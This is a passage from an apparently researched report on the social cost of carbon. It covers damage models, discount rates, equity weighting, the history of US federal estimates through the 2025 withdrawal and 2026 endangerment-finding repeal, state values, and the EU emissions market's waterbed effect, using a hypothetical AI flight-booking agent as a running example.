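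Adaptation could lower the estimates. GIVE's coastal model divides the world's shores into more than 12,000 segments and chooses the cheapest response for each, such as a sea wall or a retreat inland. This is partly why sea-level rise adds only $2 a tonne. Real governments often build too late or in the wrong place, so $2 is probably too low. Studies of past temperature swings may instead overstate damage, because people who work less in one hot year may buy air conditioning if every year is hot. Bilal and Känzig accept that their method captures adaptation imperfectly. They doubt that this matters much, since their results are similar across periods, but they concede that their figure would be an upper bound if people made an unprecedented effort to adapt.

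Economists can learn even less from past data about tipping points, such as the rapid collapse of an ice sheet. Barrage and Nordhaus allow for them by adding a loss of 1 percent of output at 3 °C, which is almost a third of DICE's total damage at that temperature. GIVE approximates the collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet but includes no other tipping points. Better climate science could narrow this disagreement, though some of the evidence may not be available until a tipping point is reached.

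### Whose losses count, and how much

The social cost of carbon depends on how much the welfare of a person born in 2120 should count, which no measurement can show. Estimates therefore assume a rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less because it comes later. At 0.2 percent a year, a loss of welfare a century from now has 82 percent of the weight of the same loss today. At 1 percent it has 37 percent, and at 3 percent only 5 percent. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds that, across published estimates, raising the rate by one percentage point lowers the result by $112 per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this is about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide. An AI agent that confused the two units would be wrong by a factor of 3.67.

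Many philosophers think we should discount future people's welfare at a rate of zero, or just high enough to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, because a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them. Economists who prefer market rates reply that this would require people today to save far more than they do, and that a government which can earn 4 percent elsewhere could leave future people better off by investing the money and passing on the proceeds. That reply works only if somebody makes the investment and keeps it going for a century, and a traveller who saves $60 by taking a cheaper flight will probably spend the money instead.

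Rennert and colleagues chose values of *ρ* and *η* that fit observed interest rates, and say that their 2 percent starting rate matches both the risk-free returns of the last 30 years and the middle of the answers in a survey of academic economists. But interest rates reflect how living people weigh their own present against their own future, so using them to weigh other people's losses is an ethical choice.

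A second ethical choice is whether a dollar lost by a poor person should count for more than a dollar lost by a rich person alive at the same time. The *η* in the Ramsey rule reflects the assumption that a dollar matters less to someone richer, which is why harm to a wealthier future counts for less. GIVE applies this reasoning between years but not between countries, so within any one year a dollar lost in Malawi counts the same as a dollar lost in Switzerland.

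Equity weights count a loss more heavily when it falls on a poorer person. They multiply each person's loss by (*c*₀ ÷ *c*)^*η*, where *c* is that person's consumption and *c*₀ is a reference person's consumption. With *η* at 1.24, a loss to someone with a tenth of the reference person's consumption counts about 17 times as much as the same loss to the reference person.

Weighting has an especially large effect on the value assigned to deaths. Rennert and colleagues value a death in the United States in 2020 at $10.05 million and scale that figure to national income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income is valued at about $1 million. Weights with an *η* of 1 would raise that to about $10 million, the same as for an American death, and an *η* of 1.24 would raise it to about $17 million. Deaths account for almost half of the $185, and many of the most exposed countries are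 poor, so weighting could raise the total substantially.

The result also depends on the reference person. If Americans consume five times the world average, using an American rather than the average person as the reference makes the weights, and therefore the social cost of carbon, about seven times as large. The difference disappears only if the analyst weights the costs of cutting emissions in the same way. A booking agent would then have to weight the traveller's $60 too, which would make it more likely to book flight B for a rich traveller than for a student.

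Defenders of unweighted estimates say that cost-benefit analysis should measure the size of gains and losses and leave redistribution to taxes and aid. They can add that anyone who accepts a weight of 17 has a much better use for $60 than a cleaner flight, such as Broome's tuberculosis charity. This argues strongly against using an equity-weighted figure only for carbon. But leaving out the weights is not neutral, because it makes a poor person's death count for a tenth as much as a rich person's.

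### The charge of false precision

The economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that integrated assessment models are close to useless for setting policy. He wrote that modellers choose their discounting parameters and damage functions with little theory or data to guide them, and that the models provide almost no information about catastrophe, which he considered the most important reason for strict climate policy. On this view, an estimate to the nearest dollar implies more knowledge than anyone has.

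Some of this criticism still applies to DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus base half a percentage point of its 3.1 percent loss at 3 °C purely on their own judgment about missing impacts. They also warn that their damage function isn't suited to warming above 4 °C. The criticism applies less to GIVE, which takes its damages from published studies and reports a range of results. But GIVE's 90 percent range, $44 to $413, covers only the uncertainties the modellers put into it. For example, the energy study it uses provided no measure of uncertainty, so GIVE treats the link between warming and energy costs as exact. The chance that the true harm lies outside the range is surely greater than 10 percent.

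Gae and Dayaratna (2025), in *Social Cost of Carbon*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, make the more political charge that policymakers can manipulate the estimates through their choice of assumptions. They tested one of the models the EPA adopted and found its results highly sensitive to how many years it covers and how much warming it assumes from a given rise in carbon dioxide. Sensitivity alone doesn't discredit a model, since one that covers fewer years should produce a lower damage estimate. But policymakers do have freedom to choose the assumptions, and they can be tempted to choose convenient ones.

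Barrage and Nordhaus reply that different models agree closely when they use the same discount rate. At 2 percent, DICE gives $176 and GIVE gives $185, and at 3 percent they give $87 and $80. This agreement suggests that the results aren't arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, because both models leave out many of the same damages and because Bilal and Känzig get more than $1,200 with a time preference of 2 percent.

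Pindyck instead asked experts how likely climate change is to cause a very large loss of output, and how much emissions would have to fall to prevent it. In a 2019 study he obtained an average of $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 after removing outliers and keeping only the experts who were confident in their answers. His method relies openly on judgment, but its results are no more precise than the models'. Curtin and Burgess go further and conclude that no social cost of carbon is "the answer". But they don't claim that climate change is harmless, and an agent that counted the harm as zero because of their criticism would be using a figure that almost nobody in the debate defends.

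For a small decision such as a booking, an agent that wants to do the most good on average needs only the average of the possible harms, weighted by likelihood. If it considers DICE's $66 and GIVE's $185 equally likely, the average is about $126 and it books flight A. If it also gives Bilal and Känzig's $1,200 a 5 percent chance, and splits the rest equally between the other two, the average rises to $179 and it books flight B. The booking then depends on whether an estimate that most economists probably consider too high should get a 5 percent or a 2 percent chance. That probability is a judgment no model can supply, and an agent that reports only "$179 a tonne" hides it.

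### Prices based on a target

A government can avoid estimating damages, as New South Wales does, by basing its carbon value on the cost of meeting an emissions target. Analysts rank the ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive and go down the list until the target is met. The cost of the last tonne they need is the target-consistent price. If a country needs to cut 10 million tonnes and can cut 6 million at £50 a tonne, 3 million at £120 and the last 1 million at £240, the price is £240.

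Since 2009, Britain has valued carbon by the cost of meeting its climate targets instead of by its social cost. Under the values it published in 2021, officials who appraise a policy or project value a tonne emitted in 2020 at £241, with a range of £120 to £361. The central value rises to £280 for 2030. With this method, officials don't have to decide how much value to place today on preventing a flood in 2200, but they do have to forecast the cost of technologies that barely exist yet, which explains much of the range.

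Kaufman (2026), in *What economists just don't get about climate change*, argues for thinking in terms of targets. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and warming depends on the total, so stopping warming requires net emissions to approach zero. Studies of the cheapest way to cut the next tonne may neglect investments, such as new power grids, that make near-zero emissions possible. The argument is persuasive for governments but less so for a booking agent, which is choosing whether to emit a few tonnes more or less.

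A target-consistent price is no better justified than the target it is set to meet. In DICE, keeping warming below 2 °C takes a carbon price of $200 by 2050, compared with $115 under the policy with the highest net benefit. For a limit of 1.5 °C, the model's value for a tonne emitted in 2020 is $3,557, because meeting the limit would require an economic collapse. A target-consistent price also falls when clean technology gets cheaper, even though each tonne emitted still does as much damage. It therefore suits only an agent whose principal has adopted a target and wants to meet it cheaply.

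Germany and Canada instead estimate the harm that emissions cause. Canada's environment ministry adopted a method close to the EPA's in 2023 and values a tonne emitted in 2020 at C$247, which is also close to the EPA's figure after conversion. The German Environment Agency values a tonne emitted in 2024 at €300 if the welfare of future people counts for 1 percent less each year, and at €880 if it counts in full. By publishing both values, the agency leaves the ethical choice to users. An agent applying any of these British, Canadian or German values would book flight B if it cost $60 more than flight A. If B cost $200 more, only the German value of €880 would justify booking it.

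## How US administrations have set, changed and withdrawn the number

The government's main estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 rose from $26 to $43, fell to $7, then went back up to $51. The EPA adopted its estimate of $190 a tonne in December 2023, and the White House revoked it less than a year and a half later (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Some of these changes followed new research and others followed elections.

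US agencies need a social cost of carbon because of a 1993 executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, the order directs agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. A rule that makes refrigerators more efficient, for example, costs manufacturers money and cuts emissions. An agency can't compare that cost and benefit in dollars without a value for each tonne of emissions.

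### From no value to a common estimate

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set new fuel-economy standards for vans, pickups and SUVs. It put a dollar value on the fuel drivers would save but not on the cut in carbon dioxide, because published estimates of the cut's value varied so much. States and environmental groups sued. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), a federal appeals court accepted that the estimates varied widely but held that the value was certainly not zero. It ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily by leaving the value out, but did not say what the value should be.

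The EPA began using a social cost of carbon after that ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). At first each agency picked its own number. The Department of Transportation's next fuel-economy rule, in 2009, used $2 a tonne for harm within the United States and $33 for harm worldwide.

The Obama administration set up an interagency working group that year to agree on a common estimate. The group averaged the results of three models (DICE, PAGE and FUND), counted harm worldwide, and reported values at discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. In 2010 it published a central value of $21 for a tonne emitted that year and $26 for one emitted in 2020. It also published a much higher value for the case in which warming does more damage than expected. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2010) repeated a warning from the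 National Academies of Sciences that any such estimate would suffer from uncertainty, speculation and missing information.

In 2013 the group raised the central value for 2020 from $26 to $43. Its *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2013) adopted the modellers' new versions of all three models, whose changes included a different treatment of sea-level rise, and kept the same discount rates and projections of population, income and emissions. The same president was in office throughout, so this is the clearest case of a revision that followed research. But the new values first appeared in a Department of Energy rule on the standby power of microwave ovens, and the government asked for public comments only months later. Opponents who thought the administration was hiding a large change had some reason to complain. By 2016 small corrections had lowered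 the figure to $42.

### The first Trump administration and the restoration

In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates. The EPA then produced its own, using models and assumptions that the Congressional Research Service describes as similar to the group's. But the EPA counted only harm within the United States, and it discounted future harm at 3 and 7 percent, the default rates in Circular A-4, the budget office's 2003 instructions for cost-benefit analysis. Its estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $7 at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent. A 2019 rule on power plants used $1 to $8 because it covered emissions in later years.

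The Obama figure, adjusted for inflation, was about $50 at the same 3 percent rate. Leaving out climate damage in the rest of the world therefore accounts for the drop from $50 to $7, and the higher discount rate accounts for the drop from $7 to $1. Neither change followed from a new finding about climate damage. The lower values helped the administration justify repealing or weakening several of its predecessors' rules.

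President Biden re-established the group in 2021. It restored the 2016 values and adjusted them for inflation, which turned $42 into $51. This change also followed a change of government and was not based on new evidence. The group called the values interim because the models behind them were about ten years old.

### The 2023 revision

The EPA's 2023 revision mixed research with policy. In 2017, before the first Trump administration published its estimates, the National Academies had recommended replacing the three models with a new framework that had a separate part for each of the four steps in the calculation, so that specialists could update them one at a time. The EPA followed this advice. It took its projections from the research institute Resources for the Future and its temperatures from a newer climate model, according to *Technical Elements*, a guide to the estimates. It also lowered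 the discount rates to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 percent, which gave estimates of $120, $190 and $340.

Fisher-Vanden, one of the outside experts who reviewed the draft, called the approach well designed and well executed, but said that it left out a significant amount that could change the estimates and that the report lacked key details. The EPA (2023) published these comments with its replies.

The official figures can be used to roughly separate the effect of the new models from that of the lower discount rates. At a 2.5 percent discount rate, the 2021 value was $76 and the 2023 value was $120, both in 2020 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's figures for a tonne emitted in 2030 show a similar rise, from $89 to $140. The new models therefore raised the estimate by a little under 60 percent. The rest of the increase from $51 to $190 came from discounting. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5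 percent raises the old models' estimate from $51 to $76, and lowering it from 2.5 to 2 percent raises the new models' estimate from $120 to $190. The split is approximate because the EPA also changed its method of discounting.

Some evidence supported the lower discount rate. In 2003 the budget office had based its 3 percent rate on the average return on long-term government debt, after inflation, over the previous 30 years. The same calculation in 2023 gave about 2 percent. The National Academies had also criticised the 2003 instructions for saying too little about effects that last for generations. But the administration chose to rely on returns on government debt and to reject the 7 percent rate, which was based on the average return to private capital. The previous administration had kept both the 3 percent and 7 percent rates under much the same economic conditions.

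The table gives every set of values for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The values from 2010 to 2016 are in 2007 dollars, those from 2017 are in 2018 dollars, and the later ones are in 2020 dollars.

| Year | Discount rates | Value per tonne | Harm counted | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | $7, $26, $42 | Global | First common estimate |
| 2013 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | $12, $43, $64 | Global | New versions of the models |
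| 2016 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | $12, $42, $62 | Global | Small corrections |
| 2017 | 7%, 3% | $1, $7 | US only | Change of government |
| 2021 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | $14, $51, $76 | Global | Change of government, inflation |
| 2023 | 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% | $120, $190, $340 | Global | New models and lower discount rates |
| 2025 | None | None | US only, if a statute requires any analysis | Change of government |

Only two of these values, the $190 and $340 of 2023, are above the $150 at which the booking agent switches to flight B.

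### Domestic or global harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in the United States does most of its damage abroad. The decision in 2017 about whether to count that damage changed the official number more than any scientific question has since 2010.

People who want to count only domestic harm point out that Americans pay for American rules. Suppose a rule costs them $40 for each tonne it avoids. The rule passes if each tonne avoided is valued at $51, but if only $7 of that benefit reaches Americans, they are $33 a tonne worse off. A government that answers to American voters arguably shouldn't impose that loss on them without saying so. For this reason, agencies were supposed to focus on effects within the country under the 2003 instructions, and to report any effects abroad separately. The argument about loyalty in an AI agent is much the same, with the government as the agent and its citizens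 as the principal.

Defenders of the global figure reply that the $7 is too low even as an estimate of harm to Americans. The models behind it add up damage inside US borders but omit most of the harm that reaches the country from outside, such as lost export markets, disrupted supplies, and conflict or migration that begins elsewhere. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that the existing models could not produce a good domestic estimate because they didn't represent enough of these connections between regions. The interagency group had earlier suggested a provisional range of 7 to 23 percent for the US share of global harm.

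They also argue from reciprocity. In a world of ten equal countries, each would suffer $19 of the $190 of harm from a tonne emitted anywhere. If each country counts only its own harm, none will pay more than $19 to avoid a tonne. If all ten count the full $190 and each pays $100 to cut a tonne, each avoids $190 of harm. But a country that cuts its tonne alone pays $100 and avoids only $19 of harm, so the argument works only if other countries respond. The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters of domestic values doubt other countries will respond fully. Canada adopted a method close to the EPA's, which counts global harm, but this doesn't show that Canada cut its emissions because the United States did.

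Reciprocity can justify using a global figure even for someone who cares only about Americans. People who accept Broome's duty not to harm others don't need this argument. For them, a domestic-only figure is the wrong measure because a farmer in Bangladesh who loses a crop to American emissions has suffered the same injury as one in Iowa.

The 2003 instructions allow agencies to report both figures, which would let readers apply either view. An agency still has to decide which figure determines whether a rule passes.

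### What the courts have decided

Federal judges have reviewed whether agencies gave good reasons for the social cost of carbon they used, but no federal court has set a value itself. Judges have mostly been more tolerant of agencies that counted global harm than of those that refused to.

In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), makers of commercial refrigerators challenged new efficiency standards, objecting that the department had compared costs to Americans with climate benefits to the whole world. A federal appeals court upheld the standards. It accepted the department's explanation that climate change is a global externality and that a national policy could properly consider the worldwide effects of American energy use. The ruling allows agencies to count global harm but doesn't require them to.

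*California v. Bernhardt* (2020) went further, although it concerned methane and came from a trial court. The Interior Department had repealed limits on the gas that oil and gas companies could waste on public land, and had partly justified this with a domestic-only value for methane. The judge struck down the repeal, holding that a president could withdraw the interagency group's documents as a matter of policy but couldn't erase the scientific and economic facts the group had relied on. Trump's 2017 order had withdrawn those documents as "no longer representative of governmental policy", and his 2025 order uses the same words.

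After Biden restored the number, two groups of Republican-led states sued, one including Missouri and the other Louisiana. In February 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana ordered the administration to stop using the interim values, but an appeals court suspended that order the next month. Appeals courts then threw out both suits, Missouri's in 2022 and Louisiana's in 2023, because the states lacked standing, meaning that they hadn't shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. The number by itself didn't require the states to do anything. It could harm them only if an agency used it in a later rule, which they could then challenge.

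This reasoning probably also protects the withdrawal of the number from direct legal challenge. A state that wants the $190 figure restored will find it hard to sue over a White House memo, and will have to challenge particular rules whose analysis leaves out the harm from carbon emissions.

### The withdrawal of 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He again disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. He also told the EPA to consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from every federal permit and regulation. Until the EPA issued guidance, any estimates had to follow the 2003 instructions as far as the law allowed.

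Under those instructions, the first Trump administration still produced a number, though a low one. Guidance issued in May 2025 was stricter. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), the acting head of the White House's regulatory office told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum and look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more. He expected the occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions to be "few to none", and told agencies not to do so even when a court ruling requires them to count the tonnes.

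Clark also prepared for defeats in court. He said he knew of no Supreme Court decision that requires agencies to put a value on emissions. If an appeals court finds such a requirement in a statute, he said, the agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", in which the government obeys a ruling in the case it lost but declines to follow it in others. The 2008 ruling against NHTSA came from an appeals court, so the administration may treat it this way.

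Trump's order objects that the social cost of carbon rests on faulty logic and weak evidence, is politicized and has no basis in legislation. Trump added that it slows decisions and makes American industry less competitive, which harms the environment by shifting production to foreign companies that use energy less efficiently. Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, said the Biden administration had used the number to advance a climate agenda at great cost.

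Critics are right that Congress has never enacted a general federal value for a tonne of carbon, but it didn't enact the dollar value that agencies routinely place on preventing a death either. The argument about foreign competitors is a better reason to check how many tonnes a rule saves than to change the value of each tonne. If a rule cuts a million tonnes at home and adds 400,000 abroad, an agency should credit it with 600,000.

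The history partly supports the charge that the number is politicized. The main value fell by about 85 percent after one election and rose about sevenfold after the next. However, most of that swing came from the first Trump administration's decision to stop counting harm abroad and Biden's decision to count it again. The 2013 increase and part of the 2023 increase came from research that any president could have used.

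Clark relied most heavily on uncertainty. He listed eight sources of it, including economic growth, population, technology and the choice of discount rate, and argued that weighing such doubtful dollar figures against more concrete costs would mislead the public. Most of these uncertainties are real, but one of the eight was whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which the IPCC regards as established.

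Critics can answer, as the court did in 2008, that uncertainty about a value doesn't make it zero. An agency worried about false precision could publish a range and check whether its decision changes across that range.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and that emissions from motor vehicles contribute to the threat. The finding legally required the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars and trucks, but it set no price on emissions. The agency had used the social cost of carbon to justify the resulting standards, which it repealed along with the finding.

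The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the EPA's analysis of the repeal with its earlier analyses of the rules. In 2024 the agency estimated that two sets of vehicle standards would avoid about 8.2 billion tonnes of emissions through 2055, and it counted the avoided harm as a benefit. In 2026 it estimated that repealing the standards would add 8.3 billion tonnes, but it gave no dollar value to the climate damage or to the health effects of other vehicle pollutants. Each time, it concluded that its action would probably benefit the country.

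The EPA tested the repeal in four scenarios. At a 3 percent discount rate, the results ranged from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion. Dividing $920 billion by the 8.3 billion tonnes of added emissions gives about $111 a tonne, so the repeal would have a net cost even in its best scenario if each tonne did more harm than that. At $190 a tonne, the added emissions would do almost $1.6 trillion of harm, while at the first Trump administration's $7 they would do $58 billion and the best scenario would still show a large net benefit. This rough calculation ignores inflation and the changing value of a tonne over time, but it shows how much the result depended on leaving out the social cost of carbon.

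It also weakens the argument from uncertainty. The EPA was unsure about oil prices and how many years of fuel costs to count, so it published a range. Its four scenarios differ by more than a trillion dollars, largely because of that uncertainty.

The EPA's main reason for the repeal was legal. It concluded that the relevant section of the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It also called the standards futile, saying they have no material effect on the climate. But even a small share of global emissions can do a great deal of damage in dollars, and in 2009 the agency had found that American vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, more than most countries produced in total.

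The repeal took effect on April 20, 2026, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. By then, opponents had challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. They include 17 health and environmental organizations, listed in Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), along with 24 states, a group of young people and an electric-vehicle trade association.

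Many of the challengers object to how the EPA reached its conclusion about futility. The agency's proposal relied on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to challenge mainstream climate science. A federal court found that the department had broken the law on open meetings and records in running the group. The EPA replaced the report with a new analysis in its final rule, and the challengers say the public never had a chance to comment on it. In July 2026 they asked the court hearing their case to pause it for 30 days so that the EPA could redo this part. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a commentary that supports the repeal, Menton (2026) calls their reason trivial and accuses them of stalling.

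Six months after the case began, the court had not scheduled arguments on the substance, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). The case was still pending on November 19, as Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*. A decision for the EPA on its legal argument would matter more than the withdrawal of the number because, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains, it would prevent later administrations from regulating greenhouse gases under the Act. A future president could quickly restore the $190 figure but would have far fewer rules in which to use it.

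The EPA has also repealed much of its 2024 rule on carbon from power plants. Health and environmental groups challenged that repeal in September 2026, and states and cities followed on October 1. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, estimates that the repeal could add 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide through 2047.

The administration's position before the Supreme Court is hard to reconcile with these repeals. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want oil companies to pay for climate damage under state law. In a brief supporting the companies, the Justice Department argued that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gases and so leaves no room for such suits. In *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick 2026), Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, says the repeal of the endangerment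 finding weakens this argument, but the department can still claim that the Constitution reserves interstate and international matters for the federal government. The Court heard the case on October 5, 2026, and had not ruled by late November. If Boulder eventually wins, oil companies could have to pay for some climate damage, though as compensation to particular places rather than as a price on each tonne.

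### States with their own values

The federal withdrawal doesn't bind the states, and several have written a value for carbon into their own law or guidance. They use it mainly when utilities plan power stations or seek regulators' approval for them.

New York's environment department set a central value of $125 a tonne in 2020, when the federal figure was $7 at most. It counted global harm and discounted at 2 percent, three years before the EPA did the same. In 2023, Minnesota's legislature told the state's utility regulators to adopt the values in the EPA's draft, with 2 percent as the central rate. Virginia has required its regulators since 2020 to consider the social cost of carbon when a utility applies to build a power plant, but lets them decide the figure. Virginia's governor included the idea in a new energy plan in 2026, according to *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon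 emissions?* (Pope, 2026).

Washington State's 2019 clean electricity law refers utilities to the estimates at a 2.5 percent discount rate in the interagency group's *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016). For a tonne emitted in 2020, the estimate is $62 in 2007 dollars, or about $76 in 2020 dollars. Because the legislature named a specific document, a president can't change the state's figure by withdrawing that document, and the EPA's 2023 research didn't change the figure either.

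## Whether an agent's carbon price reduces emissions

Flight B saves 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is worth $76 at the EPA's $190 a tonne if global emissions fall by the same amount. But someone else may emit part of what the traveller saves. At the EPA's figure, paying the extra $60 is worthwhile only if global emissions fall by at least 79 percent of the traveller's saving ($60 ÷ $76). The traveller pays $150 for each tonne avoided if global emissions fall by the full 0.4 tonnes, and $300 if they fall by only half that.

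### The waterbed effect

Suppose both flights are within Europe, where airlines must surrender a permit for every tonne they emit. When the traveller books flight B, the airlines together need 0.4 fewer permits. They buy fewer or sell the surplus, which lowers the permit price very slightly. If the cap on permits is fixed, the lower price leads a steelworks or power station elsewhere to emit 0.4 tonnes more, which cancels the whole saving. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

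Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, give a formula for what happens when someone adds a measure of their own to a wider carbon price:

change in total emissions = (1 − *L*) × (1 − *W*) × local cut

*W* is the waterbed effect, the share of the emissions cut that others undo because permits get cheaper. It is 1 under a fixed cap and 0 under a carbon tax, since a tax leaves no spare permits. *L* is leakage, the share undone because emissions move elsewhere even if the carbon price stays the same, for example when passengers switch to another airport.

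A shadow-pricing agent has to allow for the waterbed effect in its top-up. When another emitter uses the saved tonne, nobody avoids any harm, but that emitter no longer has to spend money on cutting the tonne. This is worth roughly the permit price, which the fare already includes. Leaving leakage aside, the correct top-up is therefore:

(1 − *W*) × (social cost of carbon − permit price)

If permits cost $80 a tonne and each tonne emitted does $190 of harm, a well-designed shadow-pricing agent would add $110 to the permit price when none of the emissions it avoids are emitted elsewhere, $55 when half are, and nothing when all are. Under a truly fixed cap, it would therefore book the same European flights as an agent that counts only the legal price, however harmful carbon dioxide is.

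Few caps are completely fixed. California and Québec, which run a joint market, refuse to sell permits below a minimum price and offer extra ones at several higher prices. While the market price is at one of those levels, an unused permit doesn't make the others cheaper, so nobody else emits more. Perino and colleagues use an estimate that the market has an 83 percent chance of being at such a price by 2030, which means that, on average, other emitters would offset only 17 percent of a cut.

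### Europe's market stability reserve

The EU's system responds to the number of spare permits instead of their price. Each year the European Commission counts the permits in circulation that nobody has used or cancelled. If this surplus is above 833 million, the EU auctions fewer permits over the next year and places the withheld permits in a market stability reserve. Since 2023 it has also cancelled permits in the reserve above a set limit, for a total of about 3.2 billion cancelled so far, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026).

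A permit an airline doesn't need adds to the surplus, so the reserve takes in more permits and the EU may cancel more. Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, pointed out that the long-term cap would now depend on what happens in the market, so for a while voluntary savings could lower total emissions.

Perino and colleagues later estimated how much of a saved permit other emitters would eventually use. They assumed that from 2023 the reserve would take in 12 percent of the surplus each year and would stop in 2030. If an airline saved one permit in 2025, 88 percent of it would remain in the market after one year and 53 percent (0.88⁵) after five. Other emitters would use that 53 percent, and the EU would cancel the rest. By the same method, other emitters would use only 21 percent of a permit saved in 2020, but all of one saved in 2030.

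Those rules have changed, and the reserve now takes in everything above 833 million permits when the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million. The surplus at the end of 2025 was about 1,023 million, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), so the reserve is taking in 190 million permits over the year from September 2026. In this range, each extra permit that airlines leave unused adds one permit to the reserve. If the EU then cancels that permit, the waterbed effect disappears. Perino and colleagues noted that the system would behave like a carbon tax until the surplus fell below 833 million.

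But the EU might not cancel it. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits, so that the reserve would have more to release if permits became scarce after the mid-2030s. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states agreed in October to keep cancelling permits, but only those in the reserve above 700 million, up from 400 million. Parliament approved the deal on November 24 by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

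The reserve held 400 million permits at the start of 2026. If it never passes 700 million, a permit that an airline saves today goes into the reserve and will probably return to the market in the 2030s or 2040s, when another emitter can use it. If the reserve passes 700 million, the EU cancels one more permit for each one saved. The reserve may also stop taking in permits soon. The surplus fell by about 125 million in 2025, and at that rate it will be about 774 million by the end of 2027. The Commission's July 2026 proposals would cut the reserve's main intake rate from 24 to 12 percent, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

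So for a flight within Europe booked in late 2026, the real saving could be anywhere from none to all of the 0.4 tonnes. Schuerer (2020), in *Long Term Effects of Climate Campaigns on Total GHG Emissions*, studied consumer campaigns under an earlier version of the reserve and found that the campaigns could lower total emissions, though probably by less than consumers expect. This uncertainty doesn't always affect which flight the agent books. In the earlier example with permits at $80 a tonne, it books flight A even with the full top-up.

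Cuts that firms see coming can even raise emissions. Suppose airlines expect AI agents to favour cleaner flights from 2035. They will need fewer permits then, so they save fewer and emit more now. The surplus of permits shrinks, so the reserve takes in fewer and the EU cancels fewer. Perino and colleagues credit the economist Knut Einar Rosendahl with first describing this effect. A single developer's plans would hardly affect Europe's market, but the effect is a reason not to announce a carbon price long before using it.

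### One passenger on one plane

Flights from New York to Los Angeles are under no such cap, so choosing a cleaner flight doesn't free a permit. But the plane will almost certainly fly with or without the traveller, and one passenger's weight adds only a little to the fuel it burns. The 0.9 tonnes for flight A is one passenger's share of the plane's total emissions, which is much more than the amount one passenger adds.

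In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made the general argument using the example of someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. Climate change will happen with or without that drive, and nobody can trace a particular flood or heat wave to it. He considered many moral principles and found none that showed the drive was wrong. He concluded that people's main obligation is to get governments to act, which fits well with counting only the carbon prices set by law.

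The usual reply is that a small chance of a large effect also counts. Suppose an airline drops one flight for every 100 passengers it loses, and each flight emits 90 tonnes. Losing one more passenger then has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the airline to drop a flight, so it saves 0.9 tonnes on average, which equals one passenger's share. If the airline that operates flight B adds flights in the same way, the traveller's switch adds 0.5 tonnes there on average, leaving a net saving of 0.4 tonnes.

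Switching from flight A to flight B reduces emissions only if airlines adjust their schedules to demand. If the first airline cuts its fares and replaces half the passengers it loses, it drops only one flight for every 200 passengers who switch, and the average saving on flight A halves to 0.45 tonnes. The 0.5 tonnes added on flight B would then exceed that saving, so the switch would slightly raise emissions. An airline that must keep flying a route to keep its airport slots may not drop any flights.

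Sinnott-Armstrong also doubted that one person's emissions harm anybody. The social cost of carbon avoids this problem by averaging the damage from a large pulse of emissions, so nobody has to link a particular flood to one person's emissions. But he might still deny that imposing such a tiny risk is wrong.

His argument is weaker for an AI agent than for a Sunday driver, because the agent applies the same rule to every booking. If a popular AI travel agent moves 100,000 passengers a year to cleaner planes, airlines will see it in their sales figures, so the developer who chooses the rule can't plausibly call its effect negligible.

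### Leakage to other airports and other countries

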